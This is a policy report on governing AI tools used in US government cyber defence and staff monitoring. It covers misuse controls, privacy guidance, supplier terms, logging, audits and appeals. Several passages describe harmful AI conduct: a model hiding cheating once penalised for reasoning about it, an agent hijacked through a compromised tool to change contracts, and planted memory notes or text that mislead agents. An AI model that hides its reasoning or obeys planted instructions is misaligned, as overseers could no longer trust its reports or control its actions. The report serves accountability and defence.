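AI also reduces the skill needed to search government data. An assistant that turns plain questions into database queries lets a manager do a search that once required an analyst. The manager still needs access to the data, so permissions become more important. An agency that had relied on difficult software to keep untrained people out would need to use permissions instead.

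The most serious change may be that fewer people must cooperate. Any of the 70 readers could refuse to take part or tell an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. Using a model takes only someone to connect it to the messages and someone to write the instruction. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate have long helped to protect democracy, and that autocrats could use AI surveillance to find and remove them.

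This argument calls for caution, partly because some officials who delay or leak are obstructing a lawful policy. A large monitoring programme still needs buyers, administrators and managers, and the EPA allegation became public because several such people apparently knew about it. Agencies can also use the analytics that find critics to catch misuse, such as an analyst looking up a former girlfriend. None of these cases shows that misuse has become more common since agencies adopted AI, but they show why an agency should no longer rely on cost and effort to prevent it.

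### Six controls and what they would have caught

**A written purpose** states what the tool and its data are for. Written rules did not stop the NSA staff, but they allowed investigators to say which ones the staff had broken. At CISA, a written exception listing the permitted documents would have shown whether Gottumukkala had authority to make the upload. At the EPA, someone would have had to either record that the monitoring was meant to find criticism of Trump or omit that purpose, which would have made the monitoring plainly unauthorised.

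The purpose must be narrow, because a broad one such as "protecting the Office" could justify almost any search. If the purpose were "detecting unauthorised access to payroll and licensing records", a manager could not use it to justify searching chats for complaints. The Office should also list forbidden uses, such as identifying journalists' sources or scoring employees' political views.

**Limited access** works best when the tool never receives data it doesn't need. The Office's login monitor needs times, devices and addresses, but not the text of chats. If the model had no access to the messages, nobody could use it to search them for hostile language. An administrator could later add that access, so the Office should treat any new data source as a new use that requires its own approval.

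CISA blocked ChatGPT by default, but the exception removed that protection. The agency could have allowed the service while still blocking uploads of any file marked for official use. The reported warnings alerted officials to the uploads but apparently did not stop them. Access rules can screen for a category of person more easily than for a bad motive. At the NSA, the system refused one man's search for his own home number because it belonged to an American, a protected category, but allowed him to search for his foreign girlfriend's number.

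**Recording a reason for each query** makes people pause and gives reviewers something to check. It would probably have deterred some of the NSA staff, though others might have typed a plausible excuse. One woman, for example, said she entered the phone numbers of foreigners she met socially to check that they weren't "shady characters". The Office should therefore require staff to enter the case number of an open alert or investigation, which a reviewer can compare with the search.

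With AI, an official can search everyone with one instruction. If EPA officials did set up a scan, requiring a reason for each search would not have helped, because nobody would have typed individual searches. The Office needs a recorded reason for each instruction, keyword list and scheduled task given to a model. It should also keep the instruction itself, because an official could record "routine security check" as the reason for a request to find critics.

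**A second approver** should review any search that targets a named employee who is not part of an open investigation, and any bulk search of staff communications. Reviewing every search would take too long. If the Office's fifteen analysts each run 50 searches a day, approving all 750 at five minutes each would take more than 62 hours. If only 20 of those searches target a named employee outside an open investigation, approving those 20 would take less than two hours.

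This control might have stopped several of the NSA cases in which employees set up continuing collection on someone's phone, if the approver had asked what foreign intelligence the collection would produce. It would have helped less at CISA, where someone did approve the acting director's access. If the unnamed official is right that the acting director forced the agency to grant it, the approver lacked the power to refuse. An approver for searches that a senior official requests must work outside that official's chain of command, for example in the agency's privacy office.

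**Independent review of queries** has the best record in these cases. Log reviews uncovered four of the twelve cases at the NSA, and caught the searches for the former girlfriend's email addresses after four days. Random sampling alone would have been less reliable. A reviewer who checked a tenth of all searches at random would have had about a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six searches, and would also have needed to realise whose addresses they were.

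The Office should add targeted checks to the random sample. A reviewer could look first at searches without an open case, searches for colleagues or relatives, and repeated questions to an assistant about the same person. These checks require logs that the people under review cannot alter and that reviewers can access directly. A recent audit of DOGE's data practices shows the need for direct access. After 18 months, GAO could not be sure that agencies had protected the public's data, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). Four bodies had provided incomplete information, and two others had not engaged with the audit. If anyone ran a political scan at the EPA, a reviewer who had to request the records from the people who ran it might have learned nothing.

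**Protected reporting** lets people raise misuse that the other controls miss or that their superiors have ordered. It uncovered the longest-running NSA case for which the letter gives dates. A woman told a government employee that she suspected a man of listening to her calls, and the employee reported it. At CISA and the EPA, people with knowledge of the alleged misuse spoke anonymously to reporters. The public accounts do not establish whether they had tried an official channel.

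People will not use a channel for reporting misuse if they expect punishment. In July 2026, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) accused the EPA of ignoring lawyers' advice and retaliating against employees who had signed an open letter to its head. The allegation comes from the agency's political opponents and does not concern AI, but an employee who believed it would have good reason to stay quiet.

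Monitoring tools can also expose people who report misconduct. If the Office's insider-threat model flags an email to the inspector general as unusual behaviour, it could send the whistleblower's name to the managers they have accused. The Office should exclude communications with the inspector general, Congress, lawyers and unions from the model's data. Investigators may object that a thief could use this exclusion to avoid detection. The Office could let the inspector general's staff, but not managers, examine those communications when there is separate evidence of theft.

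### What federal privacy guidance leaves out

US agencies get limited help from central guidance on privacy in this work. In March 2026 GAO reported on whether OMB's guidance dealt with the privacy problems that a panel of twelve experts had identified. The panel's ten risks included "secondary use of data", where an agency uses personal data for something other than its original purpose, and the use of AI to combine separate pieces of data and infer facts that none of them reveals alone. The staff-monitoring allegations involve both risks.

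GAO found that M-25-21 does not specify the privacy risks agencies should consider when they update their policies. The memorandum requires an assessment of privacy effects for high-impact uses, but leaves agencies to decide what to look for. An official at the Office could therefore complete the assessment by checking only for leaks to outsiders, without considering whether managers might reuse the data.

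GAO also compared OMB's wider guidance with ten challenges from the panel. The guidance partly addressed eight and fully addressed the other two, which concerned staff skills and the ability to expand AI use with privacy protections. Among other gaps, OMB had no specific measures of AI's effects on privacy and did not explain how agencies should cover AI in privacy impact assessments, which describe how a system collects, uses and shares personal information.

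GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known risks and address the eight gaps by issuing guidance or helping agencies share information. OMB did not comment. These findings concern only the content of the guidance, so they do not prove that misuse is occurring. An agency can write better rules of its own without waiting for OMB.

Better guidance would not fix a problem in the Privacy Act, which limits how agencies use personal records but allows disclosures for a published "routine use". The panel warned that agencies could interpret this exemption broadly enough to use data in AI more extensively than intended. The Office should therefore check both whether a new search matches the purpose for which it collected the data and whether a published notice could be interpreted to cover the search.

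### Whether suppliers' terms can restrain officials

An AI supplier can forbid some uses in its terms and train its models to refuse them. The argument for relying on these restrictions is that the supplier is outside the agency's chain of command, so a director who can overrule the Office's privacy officer cannot discipline the supplier's engineers. The supplier may also know when a model is too unreliable for a task, such as judging an employee's loyalty from a few messages.

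The argument against supplier restrictions is that legislatures, courts and accountable officials are supposed to determine what a government may do, and a company has no public mandate to do so. A supplier's terms could forbid something lawful and necessary, or change halfway through a contract. If the supplier withdrew the Office's triage tool during an attack because of a dispute over staff monitoring, claimants could be harmed because of a manager's misconduct.

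Suppliers' terms are also hard to enforce. A supplier may refuse a request to find employees who dislike the president, but an official could instead ask for people whose work does not fit the agency's mission. That request may look harmless unless the supplier knows how the agency will use the list. If the model runs on a network the supplier cannot see, the supplier may never learn of the request. An agency could also avoid the supplier's supervision by switching to an open-weight model.

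Suppliers' restrictions can therefore make some misuse harder, but they are a poor substitute for rules that bind the agency itself. A contract could combine the two. OMB's procurement memorandum, M-25-22, already requires agencies to have policies, including contract terms, that ensure suppliers comply with privacy rules when AI handles personal information. The Office's contract could also restrain its own managers by listing forbidden uses, requiring the supplier to keep the tool's instruction logs where managers cannot delete them, and requiring the supplier to tell the inspector general if anyone asks to remove a restriction. After a serious breach of these terms, the contract could let the supplier suspend staff monitoring while leaving network defence running.

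## Keeping records, auditing and correcting mistakes

People outside an agency can check what its AI tool did only if the agency kept a record at the time. Running the tool again may not reproduce the decision, because a language model can give different answers to the same input and the supplier may have since replaced the model.

### What a record must show

Suppose the Licensing Office's tool locks a payroll officer's account at 3.04 a.m. while she is on holiday. Seven months later, her manager cites the lock in a disciplinary case. An investigator who has never seen the tool would need the following.

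| Record | What it contains | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, its instructions, the alert threshold and the connected software | Whether a later update fixed the fault |
| Input | The alert, every record the tool retrieved and every search that found nothing | Whether the tool saw her leave dates |
| Output | The verdict, the score and the stated reasons | Whether the evidence supported the verdict |
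| Permissions | What the tool could read and change at 3.04, and who granted that access | Whether the tool exceeded its authority |
| Approval | The approver's name, the time and the screen they saw, or the rule that let the tool act alone | Whether anyone could have caught the mistake |
| Consequences | The lock, its expiry, any appeal and everyone who received the verdict | Who needs a correction |

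These details help identify the cause, which determines the remedy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace incidents to the system's design, to its context (such as its task and tools), and to errors in how an agent understands information or makes decisions. If the Office's leave calendar was offline, staff should repair the connection. If the tool read the calendar but misunderstood it, the Office may need a different model. If an intruder altered the calendar, the Office should investigate the break-in. A log that records only "account locked, suspected theft" would not show which of these happened.

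Agents need fuller records because they act over many steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It recommends recording what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, which tools it uses, and which tasks it passes to other agents. Memory records matter because an attacker could plant a false note in January that affects a decision in June.

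That delay also affects how long an agency needs to keep its logs. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch a gradually prepared attack, and that the Act does not specify which details of tool use or memory to log. Six months would be too short for the payroll officer's case at the Office.

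Storage costs would be manageable. If each AI investigation produced one megabyte of logs, the Office's roughly 10,000 daily alerts would generate about 3.7 terabytes a year. Protecting the logs would be harder, because they would contain personal data and details of the Office's defences that an intruder could use. The Office could delete routine logs after two years, restrict who can open the rest, and keep records of any decision that affected a person for as long as that person can challenge it.

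Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for government bodies, wants AI agents to produce "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" that people can review. Such logs can help, but a model's account of its reasoning may mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. An investigator should therefore start with what the agent retrieved and did, and treat its explanation as a lead to check.

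### When an agent uses a person's login

Some agents work through the account of the person who started them. If the Office's agent used an analyst's login, the log would list the analyst as the person who locked the payroll officer's account at 3.04. The entry would look the same if the analyst had told the agent to do it, if the agent had decided to do it by itself, perhaps misled by text that an attacker planted, or if an intruder had stolen the login and done it. The analyst could therefore be blamed for the agent's mistake, or could avoid blame for their own mistake by saying the agent made it.

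The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how this can also hide an attack. In their example, an intruder takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action was taken under a trusted identity. The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and recording every grant of authority between agents with an expiry date.

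The record also has to connect the agent to a person. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project at NIST, the US standards agency, to link each action to the agent that took it and the agent to the user who delegated authority to it. One of the proposed test cases would involve agents that analyse security information and take or recommend action.

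The paper is a draft that asks how to do much of this, including how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie an action back to a person's authorisation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. Agencies can do the simpler part now. For example, the Office's log entry could name the agent, the analyst it acted for, and the approval or standing rule that permitted the lock.

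Separate identities show who did what, but not who was at fault. If the analyst approved the lock after reading a summary that left out the officer's holiday, the fault may lie with whoever designed the summary. The official who accepted the tool's risk is still accountable for that design.

### GAO's audit of a CISA tool

The fullest public audit of AI in US government cyber defence shows the problems that missing records can cause. Between September 2022 and February 2024, GAO examined how DHS and its agency CISA managed these tools. DHS had narrowed 79 submissions to 21 for its first inventory of AI uses, published in 2022. Two of the 21 were for cybersecurity. Both were Automated Indicator Sharing tools, one to score shared threat indicators and the other to detect personal information in them.

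In July 2023, after a series of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO that the scoring tool was not AI. DHS's technology office said it had listed the tool because it met a broad legal definition, but the office had relied on CISA to classify it correctly. CISA staff did not know how to remove the tool from the inventory, and it was still there that November. The inventory therefore listed two cyber uses of AI at DHS when there was only one.

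GAO then compared the remaining tool with 11 practices from its framework for accountable AI.

| GAO's rating | Practices |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Involving stakeholders; technical specifications; legal compliance; human supervision |
| Mostly implemented | Clear goals; documenting the tool's components |
| Partially implemented | Defining roles; planning how to monitor the tool |
| Minimally implemented | Documenting how the system was tested |
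| Not implemented | Documenting data sources; ensuring data reliability |

Both data failures resulted from lost knowledge. CISA officials thought developers might have used invented names, emails and Social Security numbers, but the people involved had left and the agency kept records for only three years. Officials considered the data adequate, though they knew of no check on its reliability. They may have been right, but nobody could verify that. Agencies should start the retention period for a tool's development records when they retire the tool, because it can easily stay in use for more than three years.

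The testing records were also thin. CISA gave GAO five test reports, but only two were about the detection tool. One covered the human review function, and the other covered the tool's performance after its 2018 version was already in use. CISA measured accuracy but not speed, although sharing threat information quickly was one of the tool's main purposes.

### What the human supervision rating shows

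At first, CISA staff checked every indicator that seemed to contain personal information. When they could not keep up with the volume, CISA changed the rules so that only indicators with several types of personal information went to a reviewer. GAO still rated human supervision as fully implemented, explaining that CISA had considered how much human involvement the tool needed and had written procedures for reviewing flagged indicators and making sure that analysts followed the rules.

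The rating is good evidence that CISA had planned its human review and told analysts what to do, but it provides little evidence of how much personal information the process missed. GAO's explanation includes no sample of analysts' decisions and no count of personal details in the indicators that reviewers no longer saw. Even a single missed email address can identify someone. CISA had documented that changes to the rules reduced false positives, but rules that flag less can also miss more personal information.

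CISA's change may still have been sensible, because reviewers had limited time and the law allowed CISA to share personal information directly related to a threat. To judge the change, an auditor could run 100 test indicators through the system, each containing one invented name or email address unrelated to any threat, and count how many came out with the name or address still included.

GAO made eight recommendations, and its website lists all of them as "Closed – Implemented". DHS and CISA completed the work between September 2024 and January 2025. DHS wrote new guidance for checking its inventory. CISA set up a dashboard that tracks false detections and the time from detection to sharing, and it wrote documents on roles, testing, system optimisation and monitoring.

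These are improvements, but they may not have recovered the information that was lost. To document the tool's data sources, CISA described how outside partners submit threat information in a format the tool can read. That describes the data the tool processes today, but GAO had asked what data developers used to build it. "Closed" means that GAO accepted the agency's response, and GAO did not publish a new measurement of how often the tool errs. GAO had given human supervision of the tool its top rating, so none of the eight recommendations concerned it. However, CISA's new test procedures list the tool's reliance on human review as a limitation.

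### How many cases an auditor must check

An auditor measuring mistakes needs a method that suits how rare they are. The triage step at the Office closes 9,505 alerts a day, five of which are real attacks. An auditor who reads 300 of these closed alerts at random has about a 15% chance of finding even one real attack, and the reading takes 50 hours at ten minutes per alert. A 95% chance would require reading about 4,300 alerts, which would take more than 700 hours.

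Finding no real alerts in the sample of 300 also proves little. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the closed alerts are real, but 1% of 9,505 is about 95 missed attacks. The detector raises only 99 real alerts a day, so the sample could be clean even if the tool closed almost all of the real alerts.

Planting known attacks is more informative. Suppose the auditor mixes 100 of them into the alerts before triage and the tool closes five. The estimated miss rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably about 2% to 11%. For the Office's 99 real alerts, that range means two to eleven misses a day. The estimate holds only for attacks similar to the planted ones, so someone independent of the supplier should choose which attacks to plant and vary the methods they use.

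An auditor can also sample where mistakes are most likely. Suppose 1,000 of the closed alerts involved a search that found no records, and four of the five real alerts are among them. A random sample of 300 from this group would have about a 76% chance of including at least one of those four. The auditor may then find a fault that the Office can fix, but cannot use the result to estimate the miss rate for all closed alerts.

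Random sampling works well for common faults, such as missing paperwork. If 30 of 300 sampled records lack an approver's name, the share across all records is probably between 7% and 14%. The Office therefore needs random samples to check its records and planted attacks to check its tool.

### What a wrongly blocked or suspected person can do

People can challenge a decision only if they know about it. A claimant notices when a payment stops, but an employee with a high insider-threat score may never find out that investigators read her files. A useful notice gives the time and effect of the decision, the general kind of evidence behind it, and a way to contest it. The Office could write "we locked your account after an unusual login" without revealing which details trigger the tool.

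The remedy also has to be quick. At the Office, ten claimants a month lose access to money they are owed. If an appeal takes 30 days, each goes without a month's income even if they win. While it reviews a case, the Office could keep paying into a bank account that it verified before the suspicious login.

US law offers several routes, depending on the harm:

- **Loss of a benefit.** The agency's appeal process comes first, and a court may follow. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, though later cases require less for some other benefits.
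- **Discipline at work.** Career federal employees who face dismissal or a suspension of more than 14 days can normally see the reasons, reply and appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.
- **A false record.** Under the Privacy Act, citizens and permanent residents can ask to see and correct records that an agency retrieves by their name.
- **A blocked network address.** A business or foreign visitor cut off from a public website may have no formal appeal, so the Office should publish a contact who can lift a block.

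Secrecy weakens most of these routes. Agencies can exempt many investigative records from the Privacy Act's rights of access and correction. They must normally publish privacy impact assessments, but can withhold them if publication would raise security concerns. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a security clearance. If an employee lost a clearance because of a wrong AI score, the board might therefore be unable to examine the score.

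Some of this secrecy is justified. Early notice could prompt a real thief to destroy evidence, but that reason no longer applies once the investigation ends, so an agency can delay notice until then. The risk of revealing how a detector works is a reason to withhold the details from the employee, but not from an independent reviewer with a security clearance.

Appeals also reveal only the mistakes that people contest. If four of the ten claimants appeal, the other six remain locked out. After each successful appeal, the Office should search for other locks that the same version of the tool imposed for the same reason. It should also correct every copy of the error. If it told other agencies that a claimant's network address was hostile, they might keep blocking the address long after the Office restored the account.

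### Who can check the agency

Inspectors general are usually best placed to examine a tool in use. They work inside the agency, have a legal right to see most of its records and can receive complaints in confidence. But they can only recommend changes, and the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once in January 2025, and others may now hesitate to criticise a tool that the administration favours.

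GAO is further from the agency's leadership because it works for Congress, and it can compare agencies with one another. Its audit of DHS led to eight changes. But the audit took 17 months and examined only one tool in depth, and suppliers may now replace a model several times in that period. GAO's recommendations don't bind agencies, and GAO depends on their cooperation, which it did not always get in its audit of DOGE.

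Courts can order an agency to restore a payment or stop an unlawful practice. But someone must first sue and show that the practice has harmed them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. People wrongly flagged by a secret tool could face the same obstacle.

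A legislature can change the law, cut a programme's budget and compel officials to testify, so it is best placed to add a missing rule. It is poorly suited to reviewing thousands of alerts, and members may pursue or ignore a problem for partisan reasons. Often only a few committees can see classified material.

Canada combines prior approval with later review for its cyber defence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). Under a 2019 law, a minister can authorise cybersecurity activities that might otherwise break the law, but the authorisation takes effect only after the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves it. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine nearly all of CSE's records, including classified ones, and investigates complaints from the public.

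This arrangement helps with the problem in *Clapper*, since the reviewers can examine secret activity without waiting for a victim to prove it. But the Commissioner does not approve the agency's operations against foreign computers, and the review agency can only recommend changes. Neither body would routinely check individual alerts. An agency like the Office would still need its own auditor to do that, with the authority to plant test attacks without warning the team that runs the tool.

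### What contracts must secure

When a company runs an AI tool, an overseer may find that the agency has no right to test it or share its records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Several of these cases show what can go wrong, though the sample is too small to represent the whole government and only one of the 13 purchases was a cyber defence tool.

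The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool to help communities plan for disasters. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. FEMA also bought a tool for assessing damage from aerial images without securing certain data rights, so it could not share the results with federal and state partners. If the Office also failed to secure such rights, it might be unable to give its tool's output to an outside auditor.

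Vague requirements also make it hard to hold suppliers to account. Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, told GAO that the Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements so that it could get the technology quickly. The officials then could not hold suppliers responsible for weekly deliverables, and are now adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. A contract for the Office's triage tool should likewise set a maximum miss rate, set out how the Office will measure it, and provide a remedy if the tool exceeds it.

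An agency may also acquire AI without asking for it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, bought maintenance software, and the supplier added a chatbot that the requirements had not called for. A security supplier could also add an AI feature to the Office's software, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice and get approval before turning on such a feature or changing the model.

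Under OMB's procurement memorandum, M-25-22, as GAO summarises it, agencies should test AI before buying it and be able to monitor it throughout its use. For independent evaluations, they should use data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resembles the data the AI will handle in use. At the Office, the hidden test set could include the nightly payroll backup and past intrusions. If the supplier could see those cases, it could tune the tool to pass them.

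These terms are of little use without people to enforce them. The one cyber defence tool in the sample was CISA's network anomaly detector. Officials told GAO that they relied on experts to oversee the supplier but had trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, which delayed their work. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, although all four agreed to do so. The Office could reduce its need for specialists by reusing tested contract terms from other agencies.

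The contract should also give investigators access to the information they need after an incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the organisations deploying agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and make them available on request. A supplier may resist because some of this information reveals how its product works. The contract could restrict that information to named investigators who agree to keep it confidential.

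Finally, the Office needs to keep its logs in a format it can read without the supplier's software. If the contract ends in June and the payroll officer appeals in July, the investigator will still need to see why the tool locked her account.
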